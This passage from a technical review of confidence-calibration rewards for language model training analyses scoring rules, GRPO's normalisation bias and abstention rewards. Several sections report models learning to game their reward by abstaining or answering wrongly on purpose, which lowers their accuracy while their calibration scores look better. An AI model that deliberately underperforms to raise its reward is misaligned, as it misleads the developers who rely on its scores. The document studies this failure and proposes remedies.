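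If a reinforcement learning update covers only the confidence tokens, the model has no more incentive to change its answer than under ConfTuner. If the update covers the whole response, the model can also raise its reward by giving an answer it is sure is wrong. Tan and colleagues update on the whole response, so their experiments test the riskier arrangement.

### What makes a reward safe

Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence $q$: a right answer earns $f(q)$ and a wrong one earns $g(q)$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, it earns on average

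$$p\,f(q) + (1-p)\,g(q).$$

They call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions. More confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. An honest report, $q = p$, must give the highest expected reward. That expected reward must also rise with $p$, which is the "best effort" requirement. They prove that the first condition follows from the second, so only the last two need checking.

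Honesty ties the two functions together. If the average reward peaks at $q = p$, its slope there is zero, so

$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0.$$

At 80% confidence, for example, the reward for a wrong answer must fall four times as fast as the reward for a right answer rises.

To check whether the reward encourages best effort, let $E(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$ be the average reward for an honest report. Its derivative is $f(p) - g(p)$ plus the expression above, which is zero. The average reward for an honest report therefore rises with $p$ wherever a right answer is rewarded more than a wrong answer at the same stated confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, $f(p) - g(p)$ is smallest at zero confidence, so only the rewards there need to be compared. If a right answer at zero confidence is rewarded less than a wrong one, the model can increase its reward by deliberately answering some questions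 wrongly.

The Brier score alone fails this test, because at zero confidence a right answer receives −1 and a wrong one receives 0. RLCR's reward narrowly passes, since both receive 0. The plain correctness reward easily passes, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the label applies to it only in a weak sense because the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

### Where giving up breaks even

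A model can give up on a question by writing "Unknown", or an obviously wrong answer, with 0% confidence. This earns exactly 0 under each of the rewards below, so an honest attempt is worth making only if it earns more than 0.

Under the Brier score alone, as shown earlier, an honest attempt earns $-p(1-p)$, so at best it ties with giving up. Adding the correctness reward fixes this if the Brier term has a weight of 1, as in RLCR. But if the Brier term has a weight of 2, an honest attempt earns

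$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. If the correctness reward is combined with a log score at full weight, an honest attempt earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative until $p$ reaches about 0.65.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | RLCR | Correctness plus doubled Brier | Correctness plus full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
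| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A model that maximised the doubled-Brier reward would therefore attempt every question it had a more than 50% chance of getting right, and give up on the rest. With the full log score, it would also give up on a question it had a 60% chance of getting right.

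### What the models learned

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, using variants of GRPO with eight responses per question and no division by the standard deviation. In the prompts, they told the models that their stated confidence would affect their score and that they should maximise that score. They counted an abstention as a wrong answer.

They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, along with HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified. As in the RLCR experiments, the modified version omits some of the evidence. Easy questions keep both paragraphs needed for the answer, medium questions lose one, and hard questions lose both. Qwen 2.5 3B was the only model they trained on all four datasets.

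When trained with a Brier or log score and no correctness reward, no model got more than 1% of answers right overall. Qwen 2.5 3B got fewer than one answer in a thousand right on every dataset, including the easy BigMath problems, of which it got 95% right when trained with the correctness reward. For the two newer models, a judge model classed at least 94% of the responses as abstentions.

Hacking was often selective when the reward's correctness term was too small. The table gives accuracy on easy and hard HotpotQA-Modified questions.

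| Reward | Qwen 2.5 3B, easy / hard | Qwen 3 4B, easy / hard | Gemma 4 E2B, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% / 21.0% | 66.6% / 21.3% | 63.5% / 16.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% / 20.3% | 66.4% / 18.9% | 64.5% / 21.0% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 53.0% / 9.6% | 64.9% / 13.8% | 60.8% / 6.7% |
| Correctness plus full log | 20.2% / 2.0% | 62.8% / 10.5% | 66.5% / 18.1% |

The doubled Brier term reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model abstained mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. Qwen 3 4B's accuracy fell in the same pattern, and the judge model classed 53% of its responses to hard questions as abstentions, compared with 6% under the correctness reward.

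Gemma is an exception because it lost no accuracy with the full log score, which should encourage giving up more than the doubled Brier term does. The researchers trained Gemma for only 60 steps, against 500 for Qwen 2.5 3B, and report one run per setting, so the result may be due to chance or to the short training.

Tan and colleagues print some responses from the last training step of Qwen 2.5 3B with the doubled Brier term, on questions they picked to illustrate the pattern. On one question, all eight responses name the same television company, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, two responses guess "Hog", with 60% and 70% confidence, and the other six decline to answer, with 0% confidence. On a third, all eight decline to answer, with 0% confidence.

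Writing "Unknown" is reasonable when the evidence is missing, and some users would prefer it to a guess. But the model also answered fewer easy questions correctly, even though it had all the evidence for them. On hard questions, it wrote "Unknown" in some cases where it would otherwise have answered correctly from memory.

The usual calibration measures don't reveal the problem. On HotpotQA-Modified as a whole, Qwen 2.5 3B had these scores:

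| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 41.7% | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus full log | 9.5% | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The hacked model scores better on all three calibration measures because it is easy to predict that "Unknown" will be marked wrong. The last column, the average RLCR reward, ranks the models sensibly because it also counts right answers.

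Tan and colleagues warn that comparing accuracy before and after training can also hide the hacking. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 3B got 27.9% of HotpotQA-Modified questions right. After training with the doubled Brier term, it got 28.6%, which looks like a small improvement. The loss is visible only when that score is compared with the 42.0% the same model reached when trained with the correctness reward.

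### Why hacking appears on some datasets only

On BigMath, the doubled Brier term did no visible harm to Qwen 2.5 3B, which got 67.1% right with it and 67.4% with the correctness reward. On DeepMath, another mathematics dataset, the same reward drove that model's accuracy to almost zero, while Qwen 3 4B got 69.1% right. Tan and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

The average doubled-Brier reward is accuracy minus twice the Brier score, so we can use the paper's figures to calculate what the RLCR-trained models, which were trying to answer, would have received under it. A model that gave up on every question would have received 0.

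| Model and dataset | Average doubled-Brier reward of the RLCR-trained model | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, doubled Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, BigMath | 0.36 | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, DeepMath | 0.31 | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HotpotQA | 0.18 | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HotpotQA-Modified | 0.01 | 41.7% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, HotpotQA-Modified | 0.00 | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, HotpotQA-Modified | −0.01 | 41.9% | 29.8% |
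| Qwen 2.5 3B, DeepMath | −0.04 | 40.6% | 0.0% |

The models kept their accuracy where honest attempts earned well above 0 on average, and lost it where they earned about 0 or less. Habitually writing "Unknown" would have greatly reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's reward on BigMath but increased it on DeepMath. The increase would have been even larger early in training, since the model started out getting only 16% of DeepMath problems right. This explanation was formed after the fact and rests on only seven runs, but it fits all of them.

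It doesn't explain why the model didn't hack selectively on BigMath. On the hardest third of those problems, the model trained with the doubled Brier term received an average reward of −0.10, so giving up on all of them would have produced a higher reward. But its accuracy there was 31.9%, close to the 32.3% of the model trained with the correctness reward.

The model may have been unable to tell which problems were hard. In HotpotQA-Modified, it can detect from the prompt that a paragraph is missing. BigMath rates difficulty by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved the problem, and the prompt doesn't include that rating. Qwen 2.5 3B stated an average confidence of about 46% on the hard third, well above its accuracy.

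That overconfidence also protected the model's accuracy. Under the doubled-Brier reward, a right answer earns $4q - 1$ more than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence $q$, which is positive for any confidence above 25%. As long as the model kept stating 46%, a right answer earned 0.84 more than a wrong one, so the updates kept favouring right answers. To find the better strategy, the model would have had to change its answer and its confidence together, for example by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

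How often a model abstains before training probably also affects whether it learns to hack the reward. The untrained Qwen 3 4B abstained on 27% of hard HotpotQA-Modified questions but only about 3% of DeepMath problems. During training, it learned to hack the reward on HotpotQA-Modified but not on DeepMath.

### Rewards that lean toward high or low confidence

Many rewards meet Tan and colleagues' conditions, but they penalise different mistakes by different amounts. RLCR's penalty for a misstated confidence is $(q-p)^2$, so overstating by 20 points loses as much reward as understating by 20 points. Tan and colleagues arrange other safe rewards on a spectrum around it. The correctness reward is at one end and doesn't penalise overconfidence at all. A reward they call the Brier-log hybrid is at the other end. It gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so it penalises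 confident errors heavily.

The table shows each reward's penalty when the true chance is 50% and the model states 70% or 30%, along with results for Qwen 2.5 3B. The values 1000 and 4 are settings of one family of rewards, and larger values are nearer the overconfident end.

| Reward | Cost of stating 70% | Cost of stating 30% | Average confidence minus accuracy, BigMath | Same, HotpotQA-Modified | DeepMath accuracy |
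|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 42.4% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 42.0% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 42.9% |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 40.6% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 26.4% |

Tan and colleagues find that models trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end tend to be more overconfident. But most of the change happens across the first three rows, where the penalties are also growing. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalises any misstatement, so its models may be overconfident mainly because the penalty is weak. From Overconfidence-4 onward, the differences are small and don't always follow the predicted order. On ordinary HotpotQA, even the hybrid left the model overconfident by 11 points.

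The hybrid also lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on DeepMath by 16 points, although it gives no incentive to answer wrongly. Tan and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty on high confidence makes an overconfident model favour its low-confidence responses early in training. Those responses are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

A safe reward may also do little to stop a model from abstaining. Qwen 3 4B abstained on 27% of hard HotpotQA-Modified questions before training, 25% after training with RLCR, and 6% after training with the correctness reward. RLCR gives the model little reason to stop abstaining, because an honest attempt at a very hard question earns almost no reward.

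In a few runs on HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 2.5 3B kept giving a confidence of about 10 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. Its written analyses often expressed high confidence, so it probably treated 10 as the top of the scale. Tan and colleagues suggest that training reinforced the low number because it earned more reward. That can't be the whole explanation, since one of the runs used the correctness reward, which ignores confidence. The problem mostly went away when they repeated the runs, which suggests the cause was unstable training rather than a flaw in the rewards.

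### Giving more weight to right answers

The most direct remedy is to make the correctness reward large enough. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse the reward

$$R = \alpha c - (q-c)^2,$$

leaving out a constant that makes no difference. RLCR has $\alpha = 1$, and the doubled-Brier reward is equivalent to $\alpha = 0.5$. At the same stated confidence, a right answer earns $\alpha - 1 + 2q$ more than a wrong one.

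With RLCR this gap is $2q$, which approaches zero as the confidence does. A model that answered everything wrongly with 0% confidence would earn nothing extra from an occasional right answer unless it also stated a higher confidence. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a weight $\alpha$ above 1. At $\alpha = 2$, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one even at 0% confidence. Stating honest confidence still earns the highest expected reward, because the added term doesn't depend on $q$.

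They tested $\alpha = 2$ on short factual questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version reached 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. However, the confidence in these experiments came from a linear probe on the model's internal state, not from anything the model wrote. They also compared the results with those of a method that trains the model to abstain, so the comparison doesn't show whether a weight of 2 works better than RLCR's weight of 1.

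None of the models that Tan and colleagues trained with RLCR fell into the trap that worries Che and colleagues. An overconfident model starts far from it, since at 90% confidence a right answer earns 1.8 more than a wrong one. A weight on correctness somewhat above 1 looks like a precaution with little downside, though a very large weight would leave confidence little influence on the total reward.

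### Limiting the score

The log score needs more care, because at zero confidence it penalises a right answer without limit. No fixed correctness reward can make up for that, so the model must not be able to state a confidence of zero. Suppose the lowest confidence it can state is $\varepsilon$ and the highest is $1-\varepsilon$. If the log score has weight $k$, a right answer at the lowest confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one when

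$$k \le \frac{1}{\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

If the model can state confidence as low as 1%, the weight can be at most 0.22. At full weight, its stated confidence would have to stay between about 27% and 73%, which would make it much less useful. Without a correctness reward, limiting the range doesn't help, because an answer that is sure to be wrong still earns as much at the lowest confidence as one that is sure to be right earns at the highest.

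Tan and colleagues tried a calibration weight of 0.19 and a lowest confidence of about 0.5%. At that confidence, a right answer earns exactly 0 and a wrong one slightly less. The hacking disappeared, and Qwen 2.5 3B got 41.9% right on HotpotQA-Modified, against 42.0% with the correctness reward. Its ECE was 0.10, worse than the 0.06 with RLCR, possibly because the smaller weight made calibration matter less.

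Making the reward flat over part of the confidence range is different from limiting that range. Che and colleagues tried a Brier score that stayed constant for any confidence below a threshold. Every confidence in the flat region gets the same reward, so training can't correct one that is wrong. In their tests, the learned confidence drifted to the threshold, and decisions based on it were no better, and sometimes worse, than with the ordinary Brier score.

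A developer may want the model to give up when its chances are poor. Tan and colleagues adapt a safe reward for this purpose by subtracting the reward it gives for the same outcome, right or wrong, at a chosen confidence $t$. They describe $t$ as the level below which abstaining is better. If the starting reward is RLCR, however, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $(p-t)^2$ on average, while giving up at zero confidence earns $t^2$, so giving up is better for any $p$ below $2t$. A developer who set $t$ to 30% would reward the model for giving up on questions it had a 55% chance of getting right. Giving abstention its own fixed reward makes the threshold easier to control.

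### Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

The remedies so far adjust a single reward for the whole response. A developer can instead train the answer only on correctness and the confidence only on calibration. A deliberately wrong answer then has no advantage, because the calibration reward is not used to train the answer tokens. This holds for any relative weight of the two rewards and any proper scoring rule for the confidence. ConfTuner gets the same protection by applying its loss only to the confidence number.

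Ma, Wen and colleagues pursue this separation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). Tan and colleagues describe its confidence reward as the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. They object that this is not a proper score, so the model may not have an incentive to be calibrated.

How much this matters depends on how many attempts the target averages over. The average absolute difference is smallest when the model states the median of the target. If the target is the result of a single answer, the model does best to claim certainty whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, as in the earlier example. With eight independent attempts, each with a 70% chance of being right, the median share of right answers is 6 out of 8, so the model does best to state 75%. As the number of attempts grows, the best report approaches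 70%.

The separation also has to cover the reasoning. If the calibration reward applies to reasoning the model writes before its answer, training can still favour reasoning that leads to an obviously wrong answer. A stricter design applies the calibration reward only to what the model writes after the answer. The model can then learn to judge its finished answer, but it can't learn from the calibration reward to reason in ways that make its success easier to predict, even harmless ones. In the CoCA experiments described earlier, a shared reward gave higher accuracy on mathematics than separate rewards, so separation may reduce accuracy somewhat even though it removes the incentive to fail.

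## Predicting outside events: how GRPO turns a fair reward into overconfidence

A model that forecasts an election or a laboratory result cannot raise its score by failing on purpose, because it does not determine the outcome. A strictly proper score is therefore a sound reward here, even without a separate correctness reward. Standard GRPO can still make the model extremely overconfident, because it divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

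### Twenty categories with known chances

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated this step in a setting small enough to check exactly. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own random probability of "yes", between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table that held, for each category, the probability of writing each number from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward was the log score.

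With standard GRPO, the model wrote 0.01 for every category whose true chance was below 50% and 0.99 for every category whose true chance was above it. Without the division, it learned those chances correctly. Two other algorithms that don't divide did equally well: PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward, and RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others.

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real measurements. The model read a list of 15 genes that mark a trait of a cell and the name of a gene that researchers had suppressed. It predicted the chance that suppressing this gene had a strong effect on the trait. The test questions involved suppressed genes that had not appeared in training.

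| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Gene ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy barely moves because it measures only how often the forecast falls on the right side of 50%. Standard GRPO learned which side was right but lost all other information about how likely each outcome was. Someone who knew only which side of 50% each synthetic category was on, and always claimed 99% certainty, would get almost exactly the scores in the top row.

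On the gene questions, GRPO's reward on validation data began falling early in training. Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts settled, so a developer who stopped at the best checkpoint would probably have a less overconfident model than the ECE of 0.29 suggests. They also tested whether GRPO's clipping rule caused the overconfidence. It doesn't appear to, since in the synthetic experiment GRPO without the division by standard deviation had an ECE of 0.005 even with very tight clipping.

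### How the division tilts the reward

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and four responses forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, each rewarded with its negative Brier score. If the event happens, the penalties run from 0.16 down to 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.057. If it doesn't, they run from 0.36 up to 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.168. High forecasts all get small penalties when the event happens, so their penalties differ much less than when it doesn't.

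| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average | Average after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The averages weight the two outcomes by 70% and 30%. Without the division, the update favours the honest forecast of 70% most and makes 90% less likely. With the division, the update favours 90% most and makes the honest forecast slightly less likely.

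The reversal happens because GRPO divides by whichever standard deviation belongs to the outcome that occurred. Call it $\sigma_1$ if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ if it doesn't. Since $\sigma_0$ is three times $\sigma_1$ here, the division cuts the penalty for a miss to a third of its proper weight. The update is then the same, apart from its size, as a fair update for an event whose chance is

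$$\tilde p = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0},$$

which comes to 87% in this group instead of 70%.

The effect reinforces itself as the model's stated probabilities rise. When its four responses give 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, $\sigma_0$ is about seven times $\sigma_1$, and the update is the fair one for an event with a 94% chance.

To see where this ends, suppose all the forecasts in a group lie close to some value $x$. Raising a forecast slightly gains reward at a rate of $2(1-x)$ if the event happens and loses it at a rate of $2x$ if it doesn't. The average is

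$$2p(1-x) - 2(1-p)x = 2(p-x),$$

which is zero at $x = p$, as it should be. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the gain and the loss to the same size, so the average becomes proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$. The forecast $x$ has dropped out. If the event is more likely than not, the update pushes the forecast up however high it already is, and if it is less likely than not, the update pushes it down. The log score gives the same result, which is the all-or-nothing pattern in the 20 categories.

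In a group of two, this holds however far apart the forecasts are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps only the sign of the difference between them. Training therefore favors the forecast that scores higher more often, regardless of the margin. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 99% beats an honest forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

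The bias is weak at first if the forecasts start evenly spread over the scale, because the two standard deviations are then equal. Bereket and Leskovec found that the updates are nearly the same at that stage with or without dividing by the standard deviation. The bias grows as the forecasts gather on one side of 50%.

The division does less harm in mathematics, where GRPO became popular. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with a plain right-or-wrong reward the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, but the best policy is still to solve them all. In forecasting, however, every response in the group is scored against the same chance outcome, and the divisor changes with that outcome.

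### Training on prediction markets

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, encountered this bias on questions about real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. The prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the response contained no readable probability. They trained on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught the model the outcomes.

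With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote in its reasoning that the chance was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be correct, so these shares don't measure miscalibration directly, but the drop is consistent with the mechanism.

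With the division dropped, some responses switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence, and others broke off into ungrammatical fragments. The Brier score uses only the final number from each response, so it doesn't penalise nonsense written before it. Turtel and colleagues added deductions for foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations, a possible bonus for a good explanation, and a length limit. They also added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news and other sources. With these changes, gibberish became rarer but didn't disappear, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

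They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. ReMax, in the table, is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing.

| Forecaster | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training brought the model's calibration close to the market's but closed only about two fifths of the gap in Brier score. The market is still ahead mostly because its prices better separate events that happen from those that don't. The model's forecasts still contained some information that the price lacked. In a simulation that bet on one share per question, the ReMax forecasts made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433, and almost all of the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and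 60%. Where the market was confident, bets against it did no better than chance.

### A larger test of the division

Turtel and colleagues changed several things at once in their best models. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a news archive and forecast about 1,000 Polymarket events at several dates before each was settled. For each of two rewards, they ran the same training with and without the division.

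Many of these events had more than two possible outcomes, which makes the bias less predictable. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, the division reweights each outcome's true probability by the inverse of the rewards' standard deviation when that outcome occurs. This can make forecasts too extreme, as it did in their runs, but it can also make them too flat or shift probability from one outcome to another.

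The Brier score here adds the squared errors over all the outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Training with the Brier reward gave a score of 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Training with the log reward gave 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. The share of events where the model's top choice was right did not differ significantly.

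About half of the gap under the Brier reward came from unusable outputs, which were given the worst possible score. The run with the division produced 121 of them in 3,188 forecasts, and the run without it produced 3. Under the log reward the numbers were 10 and 13, so nearly all of that gap came from the quality of the usable forecasts.

The full AlphaBet method, which omits the division, lowered the Brier score to 0.626. To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model still scored about 0.06 better, whereas giving a model the articles the trained version had found improved its score by less than 0.02. Training had mostly improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities. The trained model's log score remained well below that of the market price.

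### Other forecasters

Several other projects have trained forecasters without the division:

- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used a log score to train Qwen3-32B on questions generated from news, with another model deciding how each event turned out. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.18.
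- Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The Brier score gave more stable training than the log score, possibly because its penalties are bounded. On a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison.
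- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on open questions about the news. It became better calibrated and also made fewer false claims on SimpleQA, which has nothing to do with forecasting.

On open questions the model chooses its own answer, so it could again gain reward by answering wrong on purpose. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the released reward works out to $2c - (q-c)^2$ for a readable answer, which is the safe weighting that Che and colleagues tested.

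A better calibrated forecaster may still not know much. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B to search the web and forecast Polymarket questions without seeing the price. Training lowered the model's ECE from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But answering 50% to every question would have scored better, at 0.250, and the crowd scored 0.189. When the models could see the market price, none reliably beat it.

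In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) kept the division, but models trained on the outcomes of past events settled on 50% for every question instead of becoming overconfident. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes, and in a note added in October 2026 regrets not having removed the division. The division pushes forecasts toward the extremes, so it doesn't readily explain this result.

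Levy had more success rewarding models for matching the current market price. This also avoids the tilt toward overconfidence, because every response in a group is scored against a fixed target instead of a chance outcome. But a model trained to match the market can't learn where the market is wrong.

### What this means for confidence in answers

A model that states confidence in its own answer is also forecasting whether the grader will mark it right. What each group contains determines whether GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation distorts that forecast.

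If all the responses to a question give the same answer, they share one outcome, just as in forecasting. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each question of some type, is right on 70% of them, and can't tell which. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards magnifies the small reward for stating higher confidence when the answer is right, and shrinks the much larger penalty when it is wrong. The model's stated confidence will drift toward 100% on all of these questions.

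If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the division scales them all by the same number, so it doesn't discount the errors relative to the right answers in that group. Overconfidence should therefore be worst on questions where the model repeats a single answer.

Damani et al. and Tan et al. trained without the division, so this bias can't explain the miscalibration or the hacking they found. It may partly explain why RLCR was less well calibrated on mathematics in the CalibSFT experiments, which kept the division, but those experiments also used different models and problems.

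Leaving out the division can cause problems when the reward has several parts. In a tool-use experiment in *GDPO* (2026), a small model received one reward for accuracy and another for correct formatting. With standard GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format, compared with none when the division was left out. Confidence training often relies on a format reward too, because a program has to find the stated confidence in the output to score it. The AlphaBet runs didn't have this problem, so developers probably need to check each combination of rewards.

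Training can also avoid the group comparison. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that when the outcomes are known, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, but without the noise from sampling. ConfTuner trains the confidence number this way. This is harder when the model has to reason or search before it forecasts, because the score then depends on text the model has sampled, and there is no direct way to compute how a different line of reasoning would have changed the score.

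## Rewarding "I don't know": TruthRL and stated penalties

When a model states its confidence, the reader must decide whether to trust the answer. A developer can instead train the model to decide whether to answer, by rewarding it for saying "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong.

### Where abstaining breaks even

A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average. This is more than 0 when

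$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the model does best by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A developer who wants a threshold $t$ can set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$.

Some researchers fix the penalty at 1 and change the reward for abstaining instead. If abstaining earns $a$, the break-even confidence is $(1+a)/2$, so an abstention reward of 0.5 creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

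A deliberately wrong answer always loses points under these rewards, so the easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to refuse. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right and can't tell which. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering everything scores −0.2 per question on average, while refusing everything scores 0.

### Refusals inside a GRPO group

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of 1 and trains with GRPO. It compares this reward with a two-way reward that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows the advantages, before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, for the earlier example of one right answer, four wrong guesses and three refusals.

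| Response | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.75 | +1.375 |
| Wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.375 |

The two-way reward gives refusals and wrong answers the same score, as the plain correctness reward does. The three-way reward would still have favoured the refusals if the lucky guess had also been wrong.

Under the three-way reward, a refusal's advantage is the number of wrong answers minus the number of right ones, divided by the group size, so a reward of 0 encourages refusal on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group with a refusal and at least one right answer discourages refusal, but this is true only if the right answers outnumber the wrong ones.

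In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed 50% threshold treats all questions as equally difficult. They adjust the advantage of each refusal according to how often the group's attempts succeeded. But the group average already reflects difficulty, and the threshold represents how bad a mistake is, which needn't depend on difficulty. Their method beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

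GRPO's division can change the threshold for answering when the penalty $L$ isn't 1. Suppose a model sometimes refuses a question and otherwise always gives the same answer, so the answers in a group are either all right or all wrong. The reward gap between answering and refusing is 1 if the answer is right and $L$ if it is wrong, but the division scales both gaps to the same size. The size of the penalty then has no effect, and training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A developer who set a penalty of 3 to get a 75% threshold would get a 50% threshold on these questions. TruthRL avoids the problem because its intended threshold is 50%.

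### TruthRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with another language model judging the answers. They ran the experiment with and without retrieval, which adds documents from a search to the prompt. They compared their method with R-Tuning, which teaches a model to imitate "I don't know" responses on questions it can't answer. They counted a question as one the model couldn't answer if none of 256 sampled answers was right.

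These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

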